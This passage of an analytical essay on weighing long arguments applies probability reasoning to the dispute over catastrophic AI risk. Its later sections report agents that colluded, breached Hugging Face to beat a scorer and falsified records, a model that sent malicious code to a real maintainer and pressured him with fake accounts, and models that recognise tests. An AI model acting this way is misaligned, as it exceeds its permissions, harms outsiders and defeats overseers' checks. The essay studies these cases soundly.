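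Kaufman had estimated the chances of success for cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, and Yudkowsky called his estimate an egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that his figures were conditional on the earlier steps succeeding and that he saw only one serious route to revival. He admitted that his first version had included too many categories of "other" problems, which together made up a 75 percent chance of failure. But he thinks the method is usually a good one, and points out that businesses use it to predict how many website visitors will buy something. That defence is weaker than it looks, because a business can count how many visitors get past each step, and no one has comparable data on revival.

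As a commenter on the 24-part example insists, the multiplication is correct and only the figures can be wrong. A good way to check them is to estimate the conclusion directly as well. Suppose someone says that war is 50 percent likely, and that war with Russia and war with China are each 50 percent likely. Unless the two wars could only happen together, at least one of these figures has to change.

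### When the argument itself may be wrong

The product of the steps is the probability that the whole argument is right, and a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that takes this into account. Let X be the conclusion, and let A be the claim that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

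In the five-step argument, P(A) is 0.59 and P(X | A) is 1. If the investor would still give the conclusion a 30 percent chance after finding a mistake, her credence in it should be 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.3, or about 71 percent. Someone who stops at 59 percent assumes that the conclusion is false whenever the argument for it fails.

Ord and colleagues wrote about disasters that experts consider extremely unlikely. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious mistake, and one chance in a thousand of the catastrophe if it does. She should put the probability of the catastrophe at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of that probability comes from the possibility of a mistake.

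The chance that a long argument contains an error is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also discuss a safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State, which took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of a particular disaster was below 2 in a billion per year. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be 0.3 percent, more than a million times the reported risk.

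The argument was flawed because it relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years, that people will always find that their own planet has survived, even if most planets have not. They corrected the argument and still concluded that the collider was safe, with a risk below one in a trillion.

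*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider and suggests something like a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that its safety assessment is in error. This would be an upper limit on the risk of disaster, because the collider could be safe even if the assessment is wrong. Estimating the risk would require multiplying that figure by the chance of disaster if the assessment is wrong, which Ord and colleagues call the most difficult quantity to estimate. The collider's safe operation since then hardly helps, because it was very likely whether the risk was one in a million or one in a billion. An investor judging a fund by its first few payments has the same difficulty.

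The correction matters mainly for extreme probabilities. Ord and colleagues say that if an argument gives a probability of 10 percent, allowing for a mistake might change it to 10.001 percent. The correction also applies to extrapolations. Someone who has seen a fund make 10,000 payments without a failure may conclude that the next payment is almost certain, but the chance that the fund is a fraud limits how certain she can be.

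An argument that needs every step becomes weaker as steps are added, but independent arguments for the same conclusion reduce this problem because only one of them has to hold. Physicists argued that any tiny black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider would quickly decay. If they didn't decay, they would also be unable to lose their electric charge, which would make them harmless for another reason. If that was wrong too, similar black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument independently had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million.

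### Arguments and data that somebody has selected

Observations don't protect anyone from a seller who selects which ones to show. Yudkowsky's spokesman is paid to sell the fund and has chosen which figures to present. As the Epistemologist points out, the 144 percent covers only the investors who took their money out. A promoter could also start 32 funds that each bet on one coin toss a year. After five years, about one of them will probably have won every time, and the promoter can advertise only that one.

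The weight of an argument likewise depends on how likely the investor was to hear one so persuasive if its conclusion was false. Suppose a promoter would find a persuasive argument 95 percent of the time for a sound fund and 90 percent of the time for a fraudulent one. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so his argument should hardly change her mind. Markopolos, by contrast, had no reason to go looking for a fraud, because his boss had asked him to find out how to match Madoff's returns. If an analyst like him would judge returns impossible in 80 percent of the cases where they were and 10 percent of the cases where they weren't, his conclusion multiplies the odds of fraud by 8.

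If a reader can check every step of an argument herself, who made it matters much less, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who gives it. But she can rarely check what the arguer has left out. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had already examined him, and Kotz found that this reassured them. This was true, but Madoff did not mention that the SEC had never verified his trades. Without that check, the SEC could easily have found no fraud even if there was one.

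### Which cases are similar?

An investor who distrusts both the spokesman and his critic might look at how similar cases turned out. Those cases form a *reference class*, and forecasters often call this method the *outside view* because it ignores the details of the particular case. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo complains that people now also use the phrase for other methods, such as trusting experts, extending a trend and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He thinks reference classes have earned their good reputation, and that the other methods benefit from it by sharing the name. He guesses that only about a fifth of the people who appeal to the outside view are using a reference class.

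Even a real reference class can mislead. The spokesman uses the fund's past payments, all made in full. Someone else might use all investment funds, most of which are honest but don't earn 20 percent every year. The Epistemologist would use funds that promised high returns without any losses, many of which were frauds. All three classes consist of observations, but the investor needs an argument to choose among them.

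Yudkowsky's Epistemologist suggests two conditions for relying on the outside view. There should be only one defensible reference class, and the new case should be as similar to the cases in it as they are to each other. Someone who wants to know when she will finish her holiday shopping can look at when she finished in previous years, because this year is as similar to them as they are to each other. Few interesting disputes meet both conditions. In the rest, a reference class can still supply a reasonable prior, such as the odds of 1 to 20 for the fund, which the details of the case can then raise or lower.

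### Rejecting a premise

Someone who finds a conclusion incredible can also infer, by modus tollens, that at least one of the argument's premises is false. Philosophers have a saying that one man's modus ponens is another man's modus tollens. *One Man’s Modus Ponens*, an essay that collects examples, traces the best-known use of this reply to the philosopher G. E. Moore. Sceptics had argued that nobody can know there is an external world. Moore answered that he was more certain that he had a hand than of any of their premises.

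The essay explains such disagreements by differences in people's priors, and we can work out an example. Suppose someone is 59 percent confident that all the premises of an argument are true, and has seen no connection between them and the conclusion. She then learns that the premises imply it. This rules out the possibility that the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The result depends on how probable she thought the conclusion was beforehand:

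| Conclusion, before | Conclusion, after | All the premises, after |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 71% | 42% |
| 90% | 96% | 56% |

A person in the top row gives up the premises, and one in the bottom row mostly keeps them. Both are responding correctly to the same argument. In every row the odds on the conclusion rise by the same factor, 1/(1 − 0.59), or about 2.4. With 90 percent confidence in the premises the factor would have been 10, and with 99 percent it would have been 100. So even a person who rejects the argument should find its conclusion a little more likely than before. This contradicts the strong claim that an argument gives no reason to change one's confidence in a matter of fact.

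Rejecting a claim because its implications seem absurd has been both right and wrong in the history of science. Some Greek astronomers proposed that the Earth goes round the sun. This implied that the stars should seem to shift slightly during the year, but nobody could see a shift. The theory could be true only if the stars were enormously far away. Its opponents thought this absurd and rejected the theory, but the stars are that far away. In 2011, when neutrinos seemed to have travelled faster than light, most physicists doubted the measurement rather than Einstein's theory, and they were right. The physicists had a century of successful tests to support their confidence, while the opponents of the Greek theory had little reason to think they knew how far away a star could be.

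People also treat an implausible experimental result as evidence against the method that produced it. The psychologist Daryl Bem published a series of experiments, using the usual methods of his field, that seemed to show that people have extrasensory perception. Many readers concluded that those methods were flawed. A person who refused to let theory count against an observation would have had to accept Bem's results.

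Another way to deal with a very small probability is to reject the premise behind it. The philosopher Derek Parfit considered the claim that fewer than one in a billion billion possible beginnings of the universe would have allowed life. He argued that even atheists should think God's existence more probable than that, and so more likely than a coincidence. The critic William Flesch replied that a mistake by the cosmologists is far more probable still. Ord and colleagues make the same point about safety reports.

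This reply is dangerous because anyone can use it to protect any belief. The essay quotes Thomas Nagel's account of Alvin Plantinga, who compares a Christian faced with biological evidence against the resurrection to a man accused of a crime he remembers not committing. The man may reasonably trust his memory over strong evidence against him. But other people can check how reliable memory is, and they sometimes find that a man has misremembered.

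The computer scientist Gary Drescher, whom the essay also quotes, distinguishes countering an argument, which means arguing for the opposite conclusion, from invalidating it, which means finding the step that fails. Someone who rejects a premise only because the conclusion is incredible has countered the argument but still has to explain what is wrong with it. The physicists who doubted the neutrino result looked for the error and found it. If they had checked every part of the experiment and found nothing wrong, and other laboratories had got the same result, they would have had to become steadily less sure of Einstein's theory.

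## How does the dispute bear on claims about advanced AI?

The physicists who doubted the neutrino result could search their equipment for a fault, but nobody can yet inspect an AI system far more capable than people, because none exists. Some researchers claim that such a system would probably escape human control, with disastrous results. Others think developers will learn to control such systems as they go, much as engineers learned to make aeroplanes safe. If the pessimists are right, building such a system to settle the question may kill its builders before they can report the result.

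Researchers can test the systems they have, but these are weaker than the systems in dispute. Any conclusion about far more capable systems therefore needs an argument as well as a test result.

The best-known argument for pessimism is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky, who also wrote the dialogue about the investment fund, and his colleague Nate Soares. Developers train an AI by *gradient descent*, making many small changes to the numbers inside the system until its outputs score well, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares think this gives a system drives that match its developers' wishes only under familiar conditions. They point out that natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet it produced people who love ice cream and use birth control. If an AI with similarly unpredictable drives became much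 more powerful than people, they expect it would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those drives.

People can already test parts of this argument by checking whether today's systems do unwanted things in unfamiliar conditions and whether they ignore limits to do them. Nobody can yet test whether a far more capable system would do the same, or whether people could stop it.

### Is the argument untestable?

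Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, call the approach of Yudkowsky and Soares's book closer to theology than to science. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they are hardly neutral. They complain that the chapter on why AIs would turn out badly consists largely of parables and contains almost no research on real systems. They also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of fitting their theory to events. Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about the dangers of AI long before modern chatbots existed. According to Barnett and colleagues, they did not foresee that such capable systems would be so easy to make friendly, and when that happened, they said their theory had allowed for it all along.

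Popper made a similar complaint about Adler. But the book's central claim is falsifiable in Popper's sense, because it would be false if people built a superintelligent system by present methods and lived safely alongside it. That observation would come too late to help anyone decide whether to build the system. Barnett and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they say the theory is "functionally" unfalsifiable if it predicts nothing about earlier systems. Their own view has much the same problem, because they expect developers to keep AI safe by finding and fixing the faults in each version, and the clearest refutation of this would be the disaster itself.

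They also concede that it would be unreasonable to demand that Yudkowsky and Soares produce an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence, and that a prediction about one can be credible if it follows from a theory with evidential support. This is close to Norton's position. So they reject the strong claim, and they disagree with the book about how much support its theory has. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks by misaligned*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum whose author shares much of their optimism, agrees that the pessimists' arguments are unfalsifiable but adds that this doesn't make them wrong.

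The best objection in the essay is itself a theoretical argument. Natural selection can shape a brain only through genes, which contain none of what the brain learns during life. Gradient descent adjusts the whole network directly, so Barnett and colleagues think it resembles a person's upbringing more than it resembles evolution. Someone raised in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. If training works like that, developers should get roughly what they train for. This argument doesn't rely on observing an advanced AI, but it should still make readers who were convinced by the comparison with evolution less confident. It leaves open the narrower worry that what developers train for may not be what they want.

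### Why good behaviour settles so little

Barnett and colleagues point out that the millions of people who use AI systems every day rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everybody. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply by contrasting an AI that deeply wants to help with one whose stranger drives happen to coincide with helpfulness under ordinary conditions. Both would be helpful under those conditions, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, as it was for the fund's first payments. Some versions of Anthropic's AI, Claude, have resisted attempts to make them harmful, which looks like better evidence. But another page, *Doesn’t the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, argues that many imperfect substitutes for harmlessness would also lead an AI to resist.

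Barnett and colleagues answer that we could say the same of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. A poisoner might also bring cookies, but we shouldn't suspect the coworker of being one. They are right about the coworker, but only because long experience has taught us that poisoners are extremely rare, and we have no comparable experience with superintelligent AIs.

Yudkowsky and Soares base their prior on the claim that most of the goals that could make an AI act nicely would lead to disaster if a very capable AI pursued them. Even if that is true, the goals an AI is likely to end up with could still be mostly harmless. We would need to know which goals training tends to produce, and the comparison with upbringing is a reason to expect harmless ones more often. How each side interprets a friendly chatbot therefore depends largely on its theory of training.

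If bad behaviour by AIs strongly supports the book's argument, good behaviour must count against it. The book's supplement lists six kinds of bad behaviour as support, including an AI that used blackmail and another that regularly cheated on programming tasks. Suppose a pessimist would have given a 90 percent chance that researchers would find such cases by 2025, and an optimist 60 percent. Finding them multiplies the odds on pessimism by 1.5, but finding none would have divided those odds by 4. On these figures, a clean record would have been stronger evidence against pessimism than the cases are for it.

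Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are human failings and so support a theory of human drives better than a theory of alien ones. This is a fair criticism of the word "alien", but one commenter on the essay pointed out that a superintelligent human might be a disaster too. Whether people could control a system is a different question from how foreign its motives are.

### Two incidents in July 2026

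The essay appeared in November 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI *agents*, systems that carry out long series of actions on a computer, could exploit software flaws. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from another group, Redwood Research, and describes what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

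OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They quickly worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but according to the reasoning they wrote out as they worked, they believed an automatic scorer would reject any answer reached in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and acknowledged in their reasoning that this was outside their task. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the group, and some falsified parts of the record of what they had done, though in the cases METR saw, they wanted to fool the scorer rather than people.

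In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, the model described the maintainer as a simulated character.

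Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined whether this was an honest mistake. They replayed the task in a simulation, starting just before the attack, and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. Mythos 5 still attacked even with all 16 included. Yet the more of them it had, the more often it said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

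The model also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. It often cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason. All of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and that conclusion allowed the model to continue.

They also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise:

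| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

### What had people expected?

To weigh the incidents, we need to know what each hypothesis would have led people to expect. AISI had expected better behaviour. Cyber Daily quotes the institute as saying it had not been clear that testers needed to explicitly forbid such actions when a model had been through *alignment training*, which is meant to make it act as its developers intend. The Record reports that the institute did not anticipate the extent or severity of the incidents.

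The programmer Simon Willison found the British incident "entirely unsurprising", because the testers had left internet access on and the safeguards off. RTTNews' *AI Safety Debate Intensifies After OpenAI Model Breached Hugging Face Systems* (2026) describes a similar disagreement about the Hugging Face breach, in which one group of researchers blamed weak security and another blamed the model's goals. Both groups can be right, since weak security explains how the model could breach the systems but not why it did.

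The tests help somewhat to separate the two explanations. Eight models faced the same scenarios, and their rates ranged from 0 to 60 percent, so the set-up can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's replays of the original incident support the same conclusion. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of them, and three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent, according to Kumari (2026), *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

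Yudkowsky and Soares did tell people to look for trouble in unusual cases, and these cases were unusual, but they did not say what kind of trouble to expect. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the copy of METR's report on the forum LessWrong, thought people had long ago predicted the behaviour in outline, but admitted to having had no accurate predictions of the details. The incidents support such a vague prediction less than they would have supported a precise one.

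The evidence also partly supports Barnett and colleagues. They had written that the most plausible risks were those with precedents in existing systems, and gave *reward hacking* as one example, in which a system gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. The Hugging Face attack grew out of reward hacking. The agents' failings also seem rather human. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, recalls that the agents pressed one another to make sacrifices "in a very human way", and Järviniemi and colleagues attribute Mythos 5's invalid reasons to a form of "motivated reasoning", which is common in people.

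The essay had also stressed that bad behaviour was rare. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 used the message board. But rare behaviour can become normal in unusual conditions. Of the 533 agents that METR counted as already active on the board when the attack began, over 90 percent soon joined in.

We can put invented figures on all this by comparing three hypotheses about whether AI systems respect the limits people set:

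| Hypothesis | Credence before | Chance of such incidents by the end of 2026 | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training already makes systems respect limits | 30% | 2% | 2% |
| It doesn't, but developers will fix this in time | 50% | 50% | 66% |
| It doesn't, and developers won't fix it in time | 20% | 60% | 32% |

The credence that developers won't fix the problem in time rises substantially, from 20 to 32 percent, but almost entirely because the incidents nearly rule out the hypothesis that there was no problem to fix. The odds of developers fixing the problem in time versus not doing so fall only from 2.5:1 to about 2:1. On these figures, someone who already thought training was unreliable learned little about whether the fault would last.

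People will dispute the 50 and 60 percent figures, and anyone choosing those figures now already knows what happened. Pessimists and optimists can each easily persuade themselves that they would have said 95 percent.

### When a model suspects a test

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 tried the attack in at most 1 percent of runs. This is what Barnett and colleagues would expect if developers find faults and fix them. But these later models also reasoned much more often that they might be in a test of their behaviour, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether the later models were better behaved or better at recognising tests.

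Suppose a well-behaved model passes every scenario, while a badly behaved one always passes when it suspects a test and otherwise passes 40 percent of scenarios, the same share as Mythos 5. If the badly behaved model never suspects a test, ten passes in a row favour good behaviour by about 9,500 to 1. If it has a 90 percent chance of suspecting a test in each scenario, it passes 94 percent of the time, and ten passes favour good behaviour by less than 2 to 1. The tester therefore has to know how often the model suspected a test to judge how strongly ten passes support good behaviour.

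Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that treats everything around it as a simulation might attack when it would not attack a real person. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its results as fabricated, so its rate of 32 percent is hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat such attacks as important evidence, because Mythos 5 also described its target as simulated when the target was a real person.

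A pass is stronger evidence if the model couldn't tell it was being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly and four co-authors describe an earlier study that tested four leading models in scenarios the models could not reliably distinguish from real use. The study found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging research. This is better evidence for the optimists than Opus 5.5's perfect score, although it concerns only one kind of misconduct.

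Comparing tests that models can recognise with tests they can't would help separate the two sides. If developers are removing the fault, models should behave better in both kinds of test, but if models are mainly getting better at recognising tests, they should improve much less in the ones they can't recognise. Barnett and Yudkowsky could both write down now how much improvement they expect in each kind.

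### From weaker systems to stronger ones

Yudkowsky and Soares think that even excellent tests would leave a gap, because developers can try out their ideas only before an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, and the ideas have to work after it is, on the first try. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line. They say AIs will pass through a stage when, like Microsoft, they are hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and people can observe problems and correct them. They add that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

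A participant in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* made the related point that conditions in which mistakes are fatal do differ from conditions in which they aren't, but such differences don't always matter. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. The point is correct, so a pessimist has to explain why the difference matters here. Norton would say that whether it matters depends on facts about the subject, as it did for bismuth and wax. The most important fact would be whether an AI behaves well only while it can't get what it wants by behaving badly. If so, its good record would resemble that of a fund whose manager pays every investor until he is ready to take the money.

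Some pessimists argue, as one reply to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum did, that the most dangerous behaviour won't appear until systems are very capable. This could be true, but it weakens the pessimists' evidence as well as the optimists'. The less a theory implies about present systems, the less evidence they can provide for it, and the more its defenders have to rely on their priors.

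The Hugging Face attack fell in the middle of the range that Barnett and colleagues describe. The agents could break into a well-known company's systems but couldn't avoid discovery. The attack therefore served as a warning, and OpenAI acted on it by deactivating the model mainly responsible, which its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal prototype that the company had not meant to release.

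Cotra, one of METR's investigators, drew a more alarming conclusion. She had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately to steal answers, but found hundreds working together to undermine the scoring. She wrote that, compared with the reward hacking known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to an AI takeover. Nobody can measure that distance, so this is more an expert's impression than an extrapolation. She had better grounds for her other worry, that there might be no clear warning if a later group of agents tried harder than these did to hide from people. This matters because the optimists plan to correct faults as they appear, which requires seeing them.

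### Between the two camps

Anthropic has long described its approach to safety as empirical. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) said that nobody knew how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, and that it could be anything from fairly easy to practically impossible. Anthropic argued that people could make little progress without studying real systems closely, and hoped to learn from them how hard the problem was. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses a model called Claude Mythos Preview, considers experience with earlier models, what monitoring of the training revealed, and abilities such as keeping secrets. It made sense to measure that ability only after somebody had reasoned that a model would need to keep secrets to carry out a long deception.

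In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputes the view that AIs will simply do what people train them to do. But he also thinks that it is very hard to predict AI behaviour from first principles, and that people who consider an AI grab for power inevitable have mistaken a vague argument with many hidden assumptions for a proof. He finds a more modest argument convincing, which is that training is unpredictable, AI systems have already behaved in many strange ways, and some of those ways could be disastrous in a very capable system.

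The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reaches a similar position in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. He thinks AIs with alien motives might still be reliable enough to use, even in situations unlike those in their training. He is more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he shares their alarm that people might have to try using such AIs.

### How much evidence do people need before they act?

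Carlsmith's optimism and his alarm are consistent, because people can think a disaster unlikely and still take trouble to prevent it. The doctor might wear a mask despite thinking it has only a 20 percent chance of working, since a mask costs very little. Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and would halve the chance of a loss of 100 units. It is worth taking if the chance of that loss is above 2 percent. A measure that works equally well but costs 30 units is worth taking only if the chance is above 60 percent. Someone who puts the chance at 10 percent should therefore accept the first measure and reject the second.

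Barnett and colleagues call the ideas in the book a poor basis for public policy, but that depends on the policy. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on building superintelligence, which would mean giving up any benefits such systems could bring in medicine and elsewhere. A government would need more confidence in their argument to adopt a ban than to require companies to report serious incidents. It would also need to decide how bad extinction would be, and people who agree on its probability may disagree about that. Finding a mistake in the book would not reduce that probability to zero, for the reason Ord and colleagues gave about safety reports. But if the imagined loss is large enough, multiplying it by even a small probability can justify almost any precaution, so people still have to ask whether the probability has any support.

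Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, value evidence highly but warn that governments will systematically neglect some risks if they set too high a standard of evidence for regulation. They point out that defenders of the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for more evidence as a way to delay regulation. They propose that governments that want policy to follow the evidence should first adopt rules that help people find it, and they list 15 aims for such rules.

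Good's theorem supports gathering evidence before acting when the evidence is free. But evidence about AI takes time to collect, and companies release more capable systems in the meantime. Much of it also belongs to the companies that governments might regulate. OpenAI voluntarily let METR's investigators spend six days at the company and read more than a thousand of the agents' records. However, the investigators could not run the model mainly responsible, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report noted. A law giving outside investigators access after a serious incident would burden companies far less than a ban, and people who want to see the pessimists' theory tested have as much reason to support such a law as the pessimists do.
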